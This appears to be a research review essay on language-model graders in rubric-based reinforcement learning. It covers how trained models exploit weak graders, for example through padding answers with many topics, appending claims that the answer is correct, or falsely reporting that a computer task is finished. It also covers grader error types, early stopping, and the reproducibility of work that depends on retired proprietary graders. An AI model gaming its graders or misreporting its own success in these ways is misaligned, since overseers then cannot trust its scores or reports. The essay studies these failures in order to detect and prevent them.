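The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain (the paper reports 25%, but its scores don't support that figure). The other model improved until step 350 and stayed about level after that. People wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, applied them here. With only one run per grader, the late decline of 0.015 could be chance. The final gap of 0.039 between the two models is less likely to be chance.

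Larger models were no less prone to exploiting the grader's errors. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter model did, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with human experts on about 3,200 medical and 3,200 science verdicts, using a score that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts' verdicts therefore give some support to the case against GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its 15–28% may be credits that the panel wrongly rejected.

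### The kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the training grader wrongly gave credit. They used GPT-5.4 to write a one-sentence explanation of each error and a smaller version of GPT-5.4 to sort the explanations.

One rubric requires a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. If an answer mentions the rise in plasma but not the dilution, a grader that gives credit has accepted part of a compound requirement, an error that accounted for 36% of the mistakes. If the answer mentions only a lower red cell concentration and the grader fills in the explanation, it has treated something implied as if it were stated (35%). If the answer says only that blood changes during pregnancy, a grader that gives credit has matched the topic instead of the claim (29%).

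GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as many times as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made each type of error in nearly the same proportions. These proportions hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking rubrics has some basic difficulties for any model. The similarity may also partly reflect how GPT-5.4 tends to describe mistakes, since it wrote all the explanations.

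These mistakes all favour answers that mention many topics. A model can exploit them by mentioning more of the subjects that rubrics usually cover, without discovering anything subtle about GPT-4o-mini. Its answers grew to about four times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science.

### Why the training grader doesn't show the problem

A model that has learned to fool its grader in training will also fool that grader in an evaluation, even though reusing it is the most convenient option. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked this during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to benchmark questions outside the training data. The researchers call GPT-4o-mini's score the proxy and Sonnet's the gold score, but stress that Sonnet isn't ground truth.

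On a difficult part of HealthBench, the scores given by Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini rose together at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5% of the criteria while Sonnet rejected them, and the reverse happened on only 2.5%.

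They call this exploitation because a fixed difference in strictness would keep the two curves the same distance apart, not make one fall while the other rises. However, a bias that depends on the kind of answer could also make the curves diverge. If Sonnet scored long answers lower, for example, its score would fall as the answers grew. That is unlikely, because Sonnet 4.6 favoured longer answers as a grader in QUBRIC. Late in the science run, every answer hit the length limit, so part of the 22-point fall may come from answers that were cut off. Unfinished answers are worse for readers too, but GPT-4o-mini kept rewarding them.

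Yang, Guo and colleagues propose removing a random 30–50% of the criteria from each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps them comparable. Late in training, removing about half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine.

The medical gain could easily be chance. The researchers repeated a run in only one setting, with a 4-billion-parameter model. Two dropout runs with the same settings averaged 26.2 and 23.1, and the run without dropout averaged 23.2. The main results use the 26.2, which gives a gain of 3.0 points, but the other dropout run shows no gain. The science gain is larger but comes from a single pair of runs. This group is also at Scale AI and used the same rubric collection and weak grader as Mahmoud and colleagues, so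 the two papers are not independent evidence.

An evaluator related to the training grader can also hide part of the problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the grader, then evaluated the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The paper reports two scores. Coverage, which uses HealthBench's criteria for each specific question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, which uses general criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

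A second Doubao model also measured a loss in appropriateness, but a smaller one. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers from before training that DeepSeek failed. After training, that share rose to nearly half. We would expect this increase if training had produced answers that the whole Doubao family grades favorably, but not if the two graders differed in leniency by a constant amount.

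Physicians' labels give some support to DeepSeek's grades. On HealthBench's collection of these labels, DeepSeek's agreement with individual physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Its agreement was lowest on how complex a response should be (0.45, against 0.57 for physicians). This weakness matters here because the model's answers were four times as long after training.

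Preference leakage is a grader's bias towards models trained on its own output or a related model's. Like reward hacking, it can raise a model's scores, so when a model improves more under its training grader than under others, as SEE did on HelpSteer2, it is hard to tell which of the two is the cause.

### Checking against a program

All of the comparisons so far use one language model to check another. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compared graders with programs that apply fixed rules. They trained separate Qwen3-VL-8B models to use a web browser, presentation software and the operating system. For each attempt, a grader judged from screenshots whether the model had done the task, and a program also checked the result.

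The researchers trained with three grading systems, their own SeekJudge and the earlier CUAJudge and OS-Themis, and also directly on the rules. The table gives averages over the three kinds of software. The first two columns show how much the pass rate rose during training, in percentage points, and the third shows the part of the rise that the rules didn't confirm.

| Source of reward | Rise by its own verdicts | Rise by the rules | Unconfirmed | Success on new tasks |
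|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 30.2% |

The model trained with CUAJudge as its grader made by far the most progress on CUAJudge's scores, but only a sixth of that gain appeared under rule-based grading. CUAJudge's strictness at the start of training did not prevent this. Its pass rate was initially 7.4 percentage points lower than that of the rules, but by the end it was 17.7 points higher.

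Wan and colleagues also found a weakness that may help explain this. They gave a version of CUAJudge the one screenshot that settled whether a task was complete, then added more screenshots from the same attempt. With the extra screenshots, it accepted more attempts, and the share of its acceptances that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. A model could benefit from this by producing longer attempts, although nobody has shown that this happened in training.

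OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed gain, but the model trained with it did not outperform the one trained with CUAJudge on new tasks by more than chance could explain. Throughout training, OS-Themis passed far fewer attempts than the rules did. A grader that is hard to exploit can still train a model poorly, so a low rate of wrong credit isn't enough to recommend it.

An unconfirmed pass may still be correct, because the rules make mistakes too. In a separate check on about 1,000 attempts, a grader based on GPT-5.5 disagreed with the rules 71 times. A person who didn't know which verdict came from the grader agreed with it in 48 of those cases. If the rules also wrongly rejected some of CUAJudge's extra passes, 25.0 overstates the exploitation. The low success rate on new tasks suggests that most of the passes weren't real successes, but that rate was measured with the same rules.

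SeekJudge also had an advantage in this comparison. It combines several sub-scores into one reward with a formula that Wan and colleagues fitted to about 1,000 attempts labelled by the rules. To see how much this helped, they trained a different model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the presentation tasks with a formula fitted to other data. It succeeded on 36.5% of new tasks, compared with 38.8% when trained with the original formula and 30.4% when trained with rewards from the rules.

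### Answers that vouch for themselves

An answer can also earn credit by asserting that it is correct. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric graders. The earlier researchers responded by adding criteria that penalise such text.

For example, a criterion may require that an answer contain no medical errors. Checking this takes medical knowledge, but any model can end its answer by claiming that all the advice follows current guidelines. A grader that matches topics, or that counts implied content as stated, may treat that claim as evidence that the answer meets the criterion.

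This would be especially hard to notice in SEE, where GPT-5.4 receives the answer, including any claims that it is correct, but not the self-scores. If such claims raised GPT-5.4's scores, the model would earn a higher reward for quality and could also earn the full reward for calibration by predicting the inflated scores. Its self-evaluation would look excellent when measured against GPT-5.4's scores, and a held-out grader would reveal the problem only if the claims didn't also inflate that grader's scores.

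In computer tasks, a model can exploit its grader by falsely reporting that it has finished. SeekJudge instructs the grader to check the actual state of the screen and not to treat such a report as evidence. It penalizes a false report of completion as heavily as a harmful wrong action. A grader of medical advice would find an equivalent instruction harder to follow because it has no screenshot to check.

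*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a simple test that can find such weaknesses before any training. It edits the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measures how the reward changes, in points out of 100. Rephrasing an answer without changing its meaning added about 1 point. Naming a relevant item without saying anything useful about it added 7.3, while removing the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. The same method could test for the other weakness by adding a sentence that says the answer is accurate and complete, which would take a few hundred calls to the grader.

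### Knowing when to stop

If a model learns useful things first and exploits the grader later, stopping training at the right time avoids much of the harm. The training reward can't show when to stop because it keeps rising, and having three leading models check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose using the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no second grader, to decide when to stop.

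They first show the model both the question and the rubric and have it write ten answers. They then compute how probable each answer is, word by word, with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})\right]$$

The log-probabilities are averages per token, so long answers don't count for more. Suppose the model gives a typical token a probability of 0.50 when it can see the rubric and 0.40 when it can't. The gap is then log(0.40) − log(0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the 0.40 to 0.48, the gap shrinks to −0.04. A gap near zero means the model writes nearly the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric.

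This works because the model is already good at following a rubric it can see. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice the highest score that the model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without the rubric. The answers written with the rubric are therefore a reasonable target, and their quality stayed about the same throughout training with the weak grader. The gap closes as the model learns to cover the rubrics' criteria, but its answers stop moving towards the target when it learns tricks that only raise its score with the training grader.

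In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. High correlations are easy to get when two curves both rise and then level off, so the position of the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap was at its best well before the training reward peaked at the end of training.

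The method helps only modestly here because training too long lowered the panel score only slightly. For the three model sizes trained with GPT-4o-mini in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak gave up at most 0.13% in panel score, while stopping at the training reward's peak gave up between 0.45% and 1.81%. The signal might be more useful in a run like the science one in *Rubric Dropout*, where the decline was much steeper.

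The self-internalization gap measures how close the model is to answers that follow the rubric, so it also can't show whether the rubric is any good. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap will keep closing while the answers get worse. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end.

### When the rubric is the problem

Those runs produced the clearest evidence that a better grader isn't enough. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the base model and the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but the same three graders preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

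Without the rubric, the graders also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete and worse in every other way. This fits the rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading or tedious. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and longer answers contained more false claims.

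The 78.4% depends partly on the graders' instructions. In the prompt without the rubric, the researchers told the graders to count false claims, to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, and to give a separate conciseness score before the overall one. Graders with more neutral instructions might have preferred the base model less often. The result also depends on the questions. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on the original test prompts.

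Quality fell less with a better training grader. According to GPT-5.4's ratings without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to how programs combine the verdicts. In a weighted sum, easy points can offset missing the crucial decision. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not get lost in the text. The researchers tested this explanation by changing how the reward combines the criteria while keeping Doubao-mini as the training grader.

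| Reward for Qwen3-4B in medicine | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Each trained result is an average of three runs, so this is stronger evidence than most in this area. Limiting the length barely helped, so long answers aren't the whole explanation. Asking the grader for one overall score on the same checklist helped about as much as the paper's own method (last row). The form of the verdict can therefore change the trained model considerably, even with the same grader and criteria.

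But no version recovered more than about 40% of the lost appropriateness. Since the paper didn't vary the training grader in this comparison, we can't tell how much of the remaining loss a stronger grader would have prevented.

Judging without a rubric doesn't settle which model is better, either. The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna compare pairs of answers without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% respectively of the pairs where they gave a clear and consistent verdict. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 90% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 1% of the time. The two judges therefore disagree about whether training on science rubrics improved the model, and scientists would have to read the answers to find out which judge is closer to the truth.

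## Can a training run that depends on one proprietary grader be reproduced?

On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o-mini, the weak training grader in the reward-hacking experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Other researchers will still be able to repeat the runs that used GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, but not the runs that produced the study's main result, a rise in the exploitation rate.

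Whether that makes the result irreproducible depends on the standard. At least three are reasonable, and they need different things from the grader.

| Standard | What counts as success | What it needs from the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | Identical scores and an identical trained model | The same score for the same answer, every time |
| Same recipe | Similar results from a new run | Access to the same grader, with some noise allowed |
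| Same conclusion | The claim holds with a different grader | Any grader that is good enough for the task |

The strictest standard of reproducibility is rerunning the same computation. A fixed snapshot of the grader isn't enough to meet it, because graders can return different verdicts on the same answer even at temperature zero. SEE's main run had up to 19,200 scored answers with five scores each, or up to 96,000 scores in total. If one score in a thousand differed on a rerun, up to about 96 would change. The first change would alter the advantages for that prompt and therefore the next update, after which the model would start writing different answers.

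Repeating the recipe means training again with the same data, settings and grader, and accepting slightly different results. This is what most people mean by replication. Judging whether a new result is similar enough requires knowing roughly how much results normally vary between runs.

Researchers can test whether a conclusion holds with another grader even if they can't access the original. Most claims in this area are general, such as that a small model can learn to predict a grader's scores, so they should hold with a different grader. If one doesn't, it is hard to tell whether the original result was luck or is true only of the original grader.

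### Why saved scores can't replace the grader

Saving every answer from a training run along with the grader's scores doesn't allow anyone to start a new run without the grader, because the new run will produce different answers, almost none of which will have saved scores. If the model gives each word it picks a typical probability of 0.8, the chance of it writing the same 200-word answer twice is $0.8^{200}$, or about 4 in 100 billion billion.

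Someone with a complete log could replay the run by feeding the saved answers and scores into the training program in their original order and repeating each update. This would check whether the logged data lead to the published model, apart from rounding differences. A replay can't show what would happen with a different random seed, learning rate or base model, because any of these changes would lead to new answers that need a grader.

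Saved scores are most useful for re-analysis. With the self-scores and the grader's scores for SEE's test answers, anyone could calculate how well a constant guess would have done, or check whether higher self-scores go with higher grades. The published results don't include enough information to do either. If the answers were available too, newer graders or human raters could score them.

### What SEE's release allows

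Zhang and colleagues published the code for both training phases and the software versions they used, and their paper includes the full grading prompts. The training data are easy to reconstruct because the researchers used the first 160 different prompts in HelpSteer2's training set, without filtering. The whole study, including the Llama runs and the tests with parts removed, took more than 300 GPU-hours, or a little over three days on their four GPUs, so repeating it would take little compute by the standards of this field.

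The release leaves out the models' answers, the rollout logs, GPT-5.4's replies and all model weights. The paper doesn't specify a dated snapshot of GPT-5.4, which matters little unless OpenAI adds a second to the one it now lists. The paper also doesn't give GPT-5.4's reasoning setting, so a replicator would have to look for it in the code.

| Standard | While GPT-5.4 is available | After GPT-5.4 retires |
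|---|---|---|
| Same computation | No | Only as a replay, if the logs become public |
| Same recipe | Yes, with one original run per condition to compare against | No |
| Same conclusion | Yes, but nobody has tried it | Yes |

SEE fails the strictest standard of reproducibility because GPT-5.4's scores vary between reruns and, without the logs, the original scores can't be replayed. Zhang and Yang found this variation when they had GPT-5.4 rank the same research proposals twice.

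Anyone with access to GPT-5.4 can repeat the recipe today, but they would have trouble judging the result. Suppose a second team got a calibration of 0.700 on HelpSteer2, where SEE got 0.731. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.01, two runs would typically differ by about 0.014, so a gap of 0.031 would suggest that something was wrong. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the same gap would be unremarkable. Zhang and colleagues trained each condition only once, so we don't know how much results vary between runs.

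The second SEE run, which used larger batches, is the closest to a repeat. Its quality, calibration and win-rates were all within 0.022 of the main run's. The effects of batch size and random variation could have cancelled out, and two runs are little evidence for estimating how much results vary between runs. Still, the similar results make it less likely that the gain of 0.099 over the base model was due to chance. They are weaker evidence that smaller differences are real, such as SEE's lead of 0.030 over adapted RLCR on AlpacaEval.

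Once GPT-5.4 is retired, a team could only run the recipe with a substitute grader. If the gain were then 0.05, nobody could tell whether the original result had been lucky or the new grader's scores were harder to predict. Repeating the run several times with GPT-5.4 before it is retired would resolve this, and the cost is low enough that there is little reason not to.

Nobody has tested whether SEE's conclusion holds with a different training grader. Claude and Gemini scored the finished models' answers, which changed the evaluator but not the training signal. A proper test would train SEE, adapted RLCR and a distillation-only version with a different grader, such as GPT-OSS-120B, and check whether they rank in the same order. It should compare the rankings rather than the calibration figures because those figures depend on the grader.

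### How long graders last

OpenAI's schedule listed no shutdown date for GPT-5.4 in mid-November 2026, but there are signs that the company is phasing it out. According to OpenAI's release notes for 31 July 2026, GPT-5.4 would leave the company's coding tool, Codex, at the end of August for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, but would remain available to developers. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, shuts down on 1 April 2027, less than 13 months after its snapshot date.

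The table shows how long some other graders from these studies have lasted, counting from the date in each snapshot's name. The GPT-4 date comes from an August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedule.

| Grader | Role in these studies | Shutdown date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | GPT-4 was the original grader for MT-Bench | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o-mini | Weak training grader for Mahmoud and colleagues | 14 January 2027 | 30 months |
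| GPT-4.1 | Applied the HealthBench rubrics in the same study | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | Candidate training grader in the same study | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

If GPT-5.4 lasted as long as GPT-5, OpenAI would shut it down in July 2027. That is a guess from a few examples, but model lifetimes have been getting shorter. A paper can easily take a year to get from first experiments to publication and a first outside replication.

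OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It gave three months' notice that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini would shut down on 14 October 2026, and its schedule doesn't include a reason for the shorter period. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains about the lack of the required notice. In another from the same month, a user asks whether anybody still has outputs from a retired GPT-3.5 snapshot. Someone trying to replicate a training run is in the same position if the original team kept no logs. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to arrange it through its sales team.

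Two teams that replace the same retired grader at different times can end up with different graders, even if both follow the company's recommendation. In August, OpenAI recommended that users of GPT-5 move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.

The grading prompt can also be lost. OpenAI is closing its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, along with its Evals platform, where customers could set up graders. A team that fine-tuned a proprietary model to make its own grader will lose that grader when the base model is retired. Keeping the grading prompt in the project's own code at least prevents the loss of the prompt.

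Graders from other companies have also become unavailable during research. The QUBRIC researchers and Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4, and Ayyagari lost access to an older Gemini Pro snapshot. Some of the models Ayyagari had planned to evaluate were also retired during the study, so Ayyagari used their nearest successors. The study called its graders by alias, but Ayyagari checked that the version reported by the platform stayed constant throughout, a sensible precaution when no dated name is available.

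Losing a grader damages a benchmark more than losing a model whose answers the benchmark uses. The version of Arena-Hard in Ayyagari's study compares every answer with one from a GPT-4 snapshot that OpenAI shut down in March 2026. The benchmark still works because those GPT-4 answers were saved. A grader has to score new answers, so its saved output can't replace it.

Access also depends on the provider's terms. Zhang and colleagues note that anyone who uses their code must get their own access to the graders and follow the applicable terms. These terms matter more for training than for benchmarking, because a provider can restrict which models customers may train on its output, and SEE's distillation phase uses GPT-5.4's scores as training targets. The provider can also change its rules between the original run and the replication. A careful university or company might therefore not allow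 a replication that is technically possible.

### Replacing it with an open-weight grader

An open-weight grader solves the access problem and makes an exact rerun possible in principle. To get one, the team must keep the same numerical precision, serving program and chip type, and use something like the deterministic mode that LMSYS describes for SGLang. They must do the same for the model being trained, since it writes the answers.

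The usual objection to open-weight graders is that they are worse. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this before choosing their training graders. They had several candidates grade the starting model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, then compared the candidates' verdicts with the majority verdict of their reference panel.

| Grader | Open-weight | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly accepted, medicine |
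|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B, the best open-weight grader, scored within a point of GPT-5 in both subjects and far above the proprietary GPT-4o-mini. For checking rubrics of this kind, a team would lose very little by using GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-5.

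A grader can be open-weight and still inaccurate, as Qwen3-30B-A3B shows. According to the panel, the answers met only about 29% of the medical criteria, so a program that marked every criterion as unmet would have agreed with the panel about 71% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did. The model gave credit in nearly every case that deserved it, but more than half of the credit it gave was wrong. A policy trained against it would have had many errors to exploit from the first step.

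The 92.1% agreement may have been raised by the inclusion of GPT-5.4 on the panel, since it shares a developer with GPT-OSS-120B. Once the panel's proprietary models are no longer available, nobody will be able to repeat this check on a new open-weight grader. The comparison with human experts, in which GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members, can still be repeated with a new grader because the human verdicts remain usable.

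The result also applies only to rubrics, where the grader decides whether an answer meets a stated criterion. SEE's grader scores helpfulness or complexity from 0 to 9, which leaves much more to its judgement. GPT-OSS-20B's results were uneven on proofs and medical answers, so a team would have to run its own comparison for each task.

Staying with a proprietary grader can be reasonable. The strongest models are often proprietary, and for difficult material, such as specialist medical advice, a slightly better grader may be more useful than an exactly repeatable one. Calling an online model is also much less work than hosting one. Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why people keep choosing weak graders. A small group with four GPUs may be unable to fit a large grader alongside the model it is training.

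Another argument for using a particular grader is that, if earlier papers report scores from it, a new method needs scores from the same grader to be compared with them. But this advantage lasts only as long as the grader is available. GPT-4.1 becomes unavailable in January 2027, and after that its old scores can only be compared with each other unless someone kept the answers and can score them again with another grader.

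Keeping one grader forever also preserves its mistakes, and Singh and colleagues found that such a grader may judge stronger models' answers less well than a retrained one would. An archived grader is valuable for checking old results, but that doesn't mean new models should train on it.

For most academic work, I would expect the best arrangement to be an open-weight training grader with one or two proprietary graders for evaluation.

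The training run then stays repeatable. Only the original evaluation stops being repeatable, and if the team saves the test answers, later researchers can grade them again with whatever graders they have.

### Does a panel of graders help?

A team can also depend less on any one grader by using several and taking the majority verdict. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time ($0.8^3$), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time ($3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$).

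Graders tend to find the same items difficult, however. Yang and colleagues describe this with a *beta-binomial* model, in which each item has its own probability $q$ that a grader judges it correctly. These probabilities average to the grader's overall accuracy $p$, and the error correlation $\rho$ determines how far they spread out:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

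When $\rho$ is close to 0, every item has a $q$ near $p$, and the votes are independent. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $q$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the graders are right or wrong together. The table compares independent votes with votes that have a correlation of 0.7, both at 80% accuracy.

| Correct votes out of three | Independent | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 72.5% |
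| 2 | 38.4% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| Majority correct | 89.6% | 80.5% |

When errors are correlated, tripling the number of grader calls raises accuracy by half a percentage point. Unanimous verdicts also become less reliable: they are right 98% of the time if the graders are independent, but only 85% at a correlation of 0.7. This affects measures that rely on unanimity, such as the exploitation rate.

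Yang and colleagues measured the correlation by sampling the same grader several times at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, it was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 graders and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax graders. The beta-binomial model predicted the accuracy of these juries with a typical error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 points when independence was assumed.

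In their example of a small gain, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is odd because voting should slightly lower the accuracy of a grader that is right less than half the time, since the majority is wrong more often than a single vote. The increase is about eight of the 419 pairs and may just be noise. The high correlations are better evidence that asking the same grader again achieves little.

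Graders from different developers should make less similar mistakes, and most researchers use juries of this kind as a reference. Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their graders' errors were independent, so mixing model families didn't remove the correlation between errors. All the graders in a jury had the same prompt, which may be one source of shared mistakes.

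A mixed panel can be less accurate than its best member. GLM-5.1 was right on 90.0% of the LLMBar pairs, Qwen3-32B on 67.8% and Qwen3-4B on 61.7%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 83% of the time, so a team would do better to use GLM-5.1 alone. Adding graders helps when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

A panel of proprietary graders can also be rerun only while every grader is still available. Using three graders in SEE would have required up to 57,600 grading calls instead of 19,200. A panel is therefore easier to justify for evaluation, where it can reveal that a result depends on one grader, than for supplying every reward in training. Publishing each grader's verdicts separately lets others recalculate the majority when one grader is no longer available.

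### Learning from the graders' consensus

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjust each grader's verdicts towards the consensus of a group instead of counting votes. They had ten models answer 500 Arena-Hard prompts and judge each other's answers in pairs. Some models strongly favoured their own answers. One GLM model rated itself 90% higher than the other graders did, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower. Averaging partly cancels such biases because they point in different directions.

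The method builds on Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, a model's rating $R_i$ changes according to how surprising the result was:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(r - \hat{p})$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}$ is the probability of winning that the current ratings imply, and $K$ sets the size of the change. UDA trains a small neural network to choose $K$ for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a less extreme value. The network's inputs measure how similar the two answers are to each other and to the grader's own answer to the same prompt, which can reveal self-preference. The training target is the average rating from all the graders, so the network needs no human labels.

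On 100 new prompts with human preferences, the graders' average correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The graders also disagreed less with each other, but this result matters less because the training rewards agreement, and they could have agreed on something wrong. The human comparison covers only one small set of prompts, and its correlations are calculated from rankings of only a few models.

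The paper acknowledges that consensus can be a poor target. If most of the graders prefer long answers, their average does too, and UDA may strengthen the preference. UDA can also make an accurate grader slightly worse by pulling it towards the others. The theoretical argument doesn't rule out these problems, because it shows only that total bias can't increase in a simplified model where every grader moves part of the way towards the average.

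UDA could help a team whose preferred grader is about to retire, since it makes the remaining graders' rankings more alike. But it corrects rankings of whole models, while a training run needs a reward for each rollout. The correction also depends on the graders it learned from, and the last two GPT-4o snapshots retire in January 2027.

### What a paper should report and release

Yang and colleagues report that missing records left them unable to fully explain one of their own results. They had two graders debate each LLMBar pair for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-4B debated with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points from the first round to the final verdict, reaching 89.7%. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own. The program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, so part of the rise may have come from correcting those default answers rather than from debate. Nobody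 can now tell how large that part was, because the program didn't save the graders' replies or mark which verdicts were unreadable.

They recommend reporting a grader's biases, error correlations and unreadable verdicts alongside its accuracy. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns of each grader, confidence intervals for its flip rate, a statement of which neighbouring ranks are too close to separate, and results from more than one grader. Both proposals are mainly about evaluation. A paper that uses a grader in training should also make it possible to check the run after the grader has gone, which calls for the following:

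- The grader's dated snapshot, the platform, the dates of the first and last calls, and any version name that the platform returned. For an open-weight grader, a checksum of the parameter files, the numerical precision, the serving software and the type of chip.
- The complete grading prompt, including any examples or reference answers, with the temperature, reasoning setting and required output format.
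- The program that reads the verdicts, its rule for unreadable ones, and how often it applied that rule.
- Every training answer with its prompt, training step, self-scores, raw grader reply and final score. At 5 kilobytes each, SEE's 19,200 answers would take up about 100 megabytes. If privacy or a provider's terms rule out releasing the text, the scores alone still allow some re-analysis.
- The trained model's weights and its answers to the test prompts, so that later graders and human raters can assess them.
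- At least three runs of the main method and of its closest baseline, with the result of each run and not just the average.
- A fixed set of answers that the training grader scored at least five times while it was available, with human ratings for some of them. A replacement grader can score the same set, as in the anchor audit.
- One run with a training grader from another developer, preferably an open-weight one, reported even if the result is worse.
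- Test scores from at least one grader that played no part in training. For a panel, each member's separate verdicts and the correlation between their errors.
- For pairwise comparisons, the number of usable pairs, the treatment of ties, and how often the verdict changed when the answers swapped places.
- The training grader's announced shutdown date, if it has one, and a list of the results that nobody will be able to repeat after it.
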